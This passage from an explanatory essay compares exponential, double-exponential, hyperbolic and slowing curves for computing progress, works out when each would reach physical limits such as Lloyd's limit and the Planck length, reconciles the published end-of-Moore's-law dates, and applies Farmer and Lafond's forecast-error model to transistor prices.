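So the forecast is the sum of the doubling times. The doubling time starts at two years in all four curves below.

| Curve | How growth changes | D(n) in years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant growth rate | 2 |
| Double exponential | Growth rate doubles every 30 years | 1 / (0.5 + 0.0231n) |
| Hyperbola | L = −0.1 | 2 × 0.933ⁿ |
| Slowing | Growth rate falls 2 percent a year | 1 / (0.5 − 0.02n) |

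The exponential is the easiest. At two years each, 115.4 doublings take 231 years.

For the double exponential, the number of doublings after t years is

n = 0.5 × (30 / ln 2) × (2^(t/30) − 1) = 21.6 × (2^(t/30) − 1)

Setting n to 115.4 gives 2^(t/30) = 6.33, so t is 30 × log₂(6.33), or 80 years. By then the doubling time has fallen to just under four months.

The hyperbola belongs to the family of curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted to the historical record. With L = −0.1, its doubling time starts at two years and shrinks by 0.0693 years every year, so it reaches zero, the singularity, after 2/0.0693 = 28.9 years. Each doubling cuts the time left before the singularity by 6.7 percent. The curve reaches Lloyd's limit after 115.4 doublings, when 28.9 × 0.933^115.4 years, or three and a half days, remain. This takes about 29 years in total, and the last doubling takes six hours.

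On the slowing curve, growth starts at half a doubling a year and the rate falls by 2% every year, so the total can never exceed 0.5/0.02 = 25 doublings. Forecasters call this a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more gradually than the logistic. A kilogram of computer would still become 34 million times faster, but would stop 90 doublings short of the limit.

| Curve | Gain after 10 years | Years to Lloyd's limit | Approximate date |
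|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 71-fold | 29 | 2055 |
| Double exponential | 49-fold | 80 | 2106 |
| Exponential | 32-fold | 231 | 2257 |
| Slowing | 23-fold | never | – |

After ten years, the fastest curve is only about three times as high as the slowest, which is roughly the usual spread between computers of the same year.

### The gap between 29 and 80 years

Two of these curves accelerate, but one takes nearly three times as long as the other. Ord's paper explains why. The usual formula, the one in Sandberg's rule, is f(A) = k × A^r, which always gives a hyperbola when r is greater than 1. The earlier hyperbola has r = 1.1. But other functions, such as f(A) = A × log A, also rise faster than A, and this one produces a double exponential instead. A modeller who starts from the usual formula therefore rules out the 80-year answer before looking at any data.

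Ord also argues that infinite growth is harder to achieve than the usual formula suggests. Each generation of technology helps to build the next, and growth can become infinite only if the time between generations falls rapidly towards zero. If that time has a minimum, growth can be very fast but not infinite. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) makes the similar point that models which advance in separate steps, as real systems typically do, have no singularity.

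For chips, this objection is serious because a wafer spends three months in the factory. The hyperbola's doubling time falls to three months after 25 years, when only 30 of its 115 doublings are complete. The other 85 have to fit into the remaining three and a half years. If each doubling needs at least one new generation of chips, and a generation takes at least three months, those 85 doublings take 21 years, and the total wait is 47 years instead of 29. The double exponential doesn't have this problem, because its doubling time stays above three months all the way to the limit.

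### Which errors matter

The starting value of 10¹⁶ is rough. For example, counting only the mass of the silicon instead of the whole machine would raise it at least 200-fold. The table shows how the wait changes if the starting value is a thousand times higher, if the present doubling time is three years, or if the target is Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

| Curve | Original assumptions | Start 1,000 times higher | Doubling time of 3 years | Limit of 10⁴⁰ |
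|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 29 years | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| Double exponential | 80 years | 77 | 95 | 67 |
| Exponential | 231 years | 211 | 346 | 159 |
| Slowing | never | never | never | never |

A thousandfold error is ten doublings, which moves the date by 20 years on the exponential curve, about three years on the double exponential, and three and a half days on the hyperbola. The choice of limit matters more, at least on the exponential curve, where the wait is 72 years shorter if computers must still be made of atoms, because that limit is lower. On the hyperbola, the dates for the two limits are within six weeks of each other.

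The assumption about how the doubling time changes has a much larger effect on the accelerating curves. Halving L to −0.05 moves the hyperbola's arrival from 29 years to 57. The double exponential takes 80 years if the growth rate doubles every 30 years, but 110 if it doubles every 57, as it does on the curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century. These changes to the assumptions are small, and nobody knows the true values well. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* concludes that statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate a singularity date reliably.

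The slowing curve is the most sensitive of all. It reaches Lloyd's limit only if the growth rate falls by less than 0.5/115.4, or 0.43 percent a year. At 0.3 percent the wait is about 390 years, at 0.4 percent about 640, and at 0.5 percent the curve levels off 15 doublings below the limit. The record of transistor density suggests that a decline faster than 0.43 percent is more realistic. Its doubling time lengthened from two years to more than three, so its growth rate fell by at least a third. Even spread over fifty years, that decline was about 0.8 percent a year. At that pace, density would stop growing long before it had doubled 115 times. A new technology might restore the old rate, but extrapolating for two centuries means assuming that this happens every time growth slows.

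### From 45 nanometres to the Planck length

Extrapolating size gives a different set of dates. Shrinking the 45-nanometre gate spacing to the Planck length takes 91 halvings. If density on a flat chip doubles every two years, each halving of length takes four years, so reaching the Planck length takes 365 years. Starting from 10 nanometres, which is closer to the size of the smallest parts, leaves 89 halvings, or 356 years.

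The date depends on which quantity doubles every two years. If length halved in that time, the shrinking would take 182 years. If the measure were the number of parts in a solid block, each halving of length would count as three doublings and take six years, for a total of about 550 years. Each is a possible reading of "Moore's law continues", and the physical limits are the same under all of them.

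We can also apply the four curves to the density of a flat chip and compare a near limit, the width of a silicon atom, with the distant one.

| Curve | Years until gate spacing equals a silicon atom | Years to the Planck length |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 19 | 29 |
| Double exponential | 24 | 97 |
| Exponential | 31 | 365 |
| Slowing | 49 | never |

On all four curves, the spacing shrinks to the width of an atom within about fifty years. The slowing curve never gets near the Planck length, but it still has enough doublings to shrink the spacing to a twenty-fifth of an atom's width. A working transistor needs many atoms, so flat silicon chips would have to depart from all four curves even sooner. The choice of curve moves the date of reaching an atom's width by thirty years and determines whether the spacing ever reaches the Planck length.

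### Where the published dates come from

Several physicists and engineers have published dates for the end of Moore's law that range from less than a century to six centuries away. They all extrapolated at nearly the same constant rate, but their dates differ because they measured different things.

Vidal, citing a 2005 book by Lloyd, says that Moore's law would reach the ultimate computer by 2205. In a 2000 paper, Lloyd estimated that it would take 250 years to close the gap of forty powers of ten between existing computers, at 10¹⁰ operations per second, and the ultimate laptop. The two estimates differ by about 45 years because they use different doubling times. The 2000 paper circulated in two versions. One gives a doubling time of two years, while the version quoted in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (Lloyd, 2001) gives 18 months. At 18 months, 135 doublings take 203 years,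 which fits 2205 well. The estimate of 250 years implies a doubling time of a little under two years.

In Physics Today in 2009, Levitin estimated that processors would reach their physical speed limit in 75 to 80 years. He used the limit on how many operations per second a given amount of energy allows, and put the best processors a factor of 10¹⁶, or about 53 doublings, below it. This gap is much smaller than Lloyd's, presumably because Levitin left out the energy contained in the computer's mass. At 18 months each, 53 doublings take 80 years. But the same article describes Moore's law as a doubling every two years or so, and says that processors had become about 30 times faster in ten years, which is about the same rate. At two years each, 53 doublings would take 106 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told the magazine that even 75 years was extremely optimistic, and that Moore's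 law would probably last no more than 20.

Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilization. They based this on the 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits that one civilization could process in the whole future of the universe. Reaching that number from a single bit would take 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months per doubling, which matches their figure.

A more realistic starting total brings the limit closer. When a rate doubles every 18 months, the total processed so far equals about 2.2 years of processing at the current rate. For a single machine with 10¹⁶ operations per second, counting one bit per operation, that is 7 × 10²³ bits. The limit is then 320 doublings away, or 480 years, and counting the world's many other machines would shorten the time further. Even so, 480 years is much too long for a forecast, because the limit includes matter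 from billions of light years away, and nobody can collect anything from farther than 480 light years in that time.

Lloyd (2002), in *The Computational Universe*, also arrived at about 600 years using a different quantity. He divided the energy of the visible universe by Planck's constant and multiplied the result by the universe's age to get about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. The agreement only weakly supports the date, because both calculations end at nearly the same power of ten and both dates fit the same assumptions about the start and the doubling time.

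The 26 decades in Voinigescu's joke on his University of Toronto page are counted from one nanometre, with ten years for each tenfold reduction in length. On a flat chip, each such reduction increases density a hundredfold, which over ten years is again a doubling every 18 months.

| Published date | What grows | Start and limit | Doublings | Years at 18 months | Years at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
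| Lloyd, 2205 | Operations per second in one kilogram | 10¹⁰ to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 135 | 203 | 271 |
| Levitin, 75 to 80 years | Operations per second for a given energy | Factor of 10¹⁶ | 53 | 80 | 106 |
| Krauss and Starkman, 600 years | Bits processed in total | 1 to 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ | 399 | 599 | 798 |
| Voinigescu, 26 decades | Density of parts on a flat chip | 1 nanometre to the Planck length | 171 | 257 | 343 |

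All four dates fit the popular version of Moore's law, with a doubling time of 18 months. With a doubling time of two years, every wait is a third longer. All four calculations assume a constant doubling time, so they cannot show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Lloyd, at least, thought it "highly unlikely" that such progress could continue.

Lloyd wrote in 2000 that two more decades of the same progress would produce computers that process information at the scale of individual atoms. Mass-produced chips are still nowhere near that scale. His extrapolation of speed has been much more accurate. If its arithmetic isn't converted into bit flips, the DGX Spark performs about 40,000 times as many operations per second per kilogram as the computers Lloyd started from, a doubling every 20 months. But much of this increase is a one-time gain from special circuits and 4-bit numbers.

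### Testing forecasts on the past

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested cost forecasts against later data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They also derived a formula for how large the forecast errors should be.

They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost moves in yearly steps:

this year's value = last year's value + μ + a random shock

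Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling, and K is the typical size of a shock. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage makes chips 20 percent more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year is also 20 percent higher. In an earlier comparison of forecasting laws, Nagy and three co-authors instead treated shocks as temporary departures from a fixed line, and their short-term forecasts were less accurate on average.

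To forecast τ years ahead, the method extends the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term of the squared error comes from future shocks, which partly cancel, so it grows only in proportion to τ. The second term comes from errors in measuring the past trend. An error in the slope does not cancel, so doubling the horizon doubles its effect on the forecast and quadruples this term. A longer record makes the second term smaller.

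In the data, a year of fast improvement tended to follow another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a constant, θ, which they set to 0.63 for all technologies because that value best matched the forecast errors. With a long record, adding θ almost doubles the expected squared error of a forecast.

The tests started from each possible date in the past, used only the six most recent yearly costs, and forecast every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon almost exactly as the formula predicts, which is impressive for such a simple model applied to technologies as different as beer and memory chips.

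The choice of technologies makes the method look better in these tests. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining technologies, progress over longer horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Accelerating curves have done less well on this test, though there are few examples. Von Foerster's 1960 hyperbola for world population held for only about a decade, because population left its hyperbolic trend around 1970, according to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020).

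Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, tested a broader claim, that milestones in the history of the universe keep arriving faster and faster. About 20 years earlier he had collected 28 of them, in a list that believers in a coming singularity also used. If the trend had continued, there should have been five more by 2024, but Modis counted none. His own S-curve puts the next one at around 2033. This is weaker evidence than a series of prices because it depends heavily on what counts as a milestone. Someone who included large language models, for example, would get a different count.

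*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* narrowed 5,498 search results to 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation and noted that forecasters have no generally accepted best method.

### Twenty years and two hundred years

Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors come from 38 years of prices. The price fell at a logarithmic rate of 50 percent a year, which halves it every 17 months, and K was 0.24. With 38 years of data there are 37 yearly changes, so m is 37. For a forecast 20 years ahead,

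τ + τ²/m = 20 + 400/37 = 30.8

The correction for runs of good and bad years raises this to 57. Multiplying by K² and taking the square root gives a typical error of 1.8 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of six. For 200 years, the same steps give 1,281 before the correction and a typical error of 11.8.

| | 20 years ahead | 200 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fall in price | 22,000-fold | 3 × 10⁴³-fold |
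| The same in halvings | 14 | 144 |
| 95 percent range in halvings | 9 to 20 | 110 to 178 |
| The same range as an error in timing | 7 years either way | 47 years either way |
| Share of the squared error due to the slope | about a third | more than four fifths |

Over 20 years, the formula predicts a fall in price of between about 600-fold and 800,000-fold, which is a wide but useful range. Recent chips suggest that even this range may be too narrow. For the nine years between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, the formula predicts a 90-fold rise in the number of transistors per dollar, with a 95 percent range of roughly 10-fold to 770-fold, but the number rose only 2.5-fold. The chips' prices cover more than the transistors, but the error is more than three times the typical error for a nine-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and argue that breaks are not large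 or common enough to make forecasting useless, though the break in transistor prices seems to have been large.

The 200-year forecast has an uncertainty of 47 years either way, which is much smaller than the differences between the four curves, one of which gives a date 29 years away and another no date at all. The range is so narrow because the formula assumes a constant rate of improvement. It allows for error in measuring that rate, but not for the rate rising, falling or dropping to zero.

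No test supports using it that far ahead. The main tests stop at 20 years. Farmer and Lafond also tried horizons of up to 73 years and found little difference, but the longest record in their data is 79 years of American milk prices, and no other exceeds 40. Since each forecast needs six years of prior data, every test beyond 34 years uses only milk prices. Milk became about 2 percent cheaper a year, so it is a poor guide to a technology that improves by 50 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond also mention that, because long records of computing show superexponential growth, Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

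A simpler reason to distrust the longer forecast is that it implies more transistors per dollar than seems physically possible. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and cost $30,000 in 2023, so a dollar bought about 2.7 million. If prices fell for 200 years as the formula predicts, a dollar would buy 7 × 10⁴⁹ transistors, about half the number of atoms in the Earth. At the pessimistic end of the 95 percent range, it would still buy 4 × 10³⁹, which would weigh 200 billion tonnes even if each transistor were a single silicon atom.
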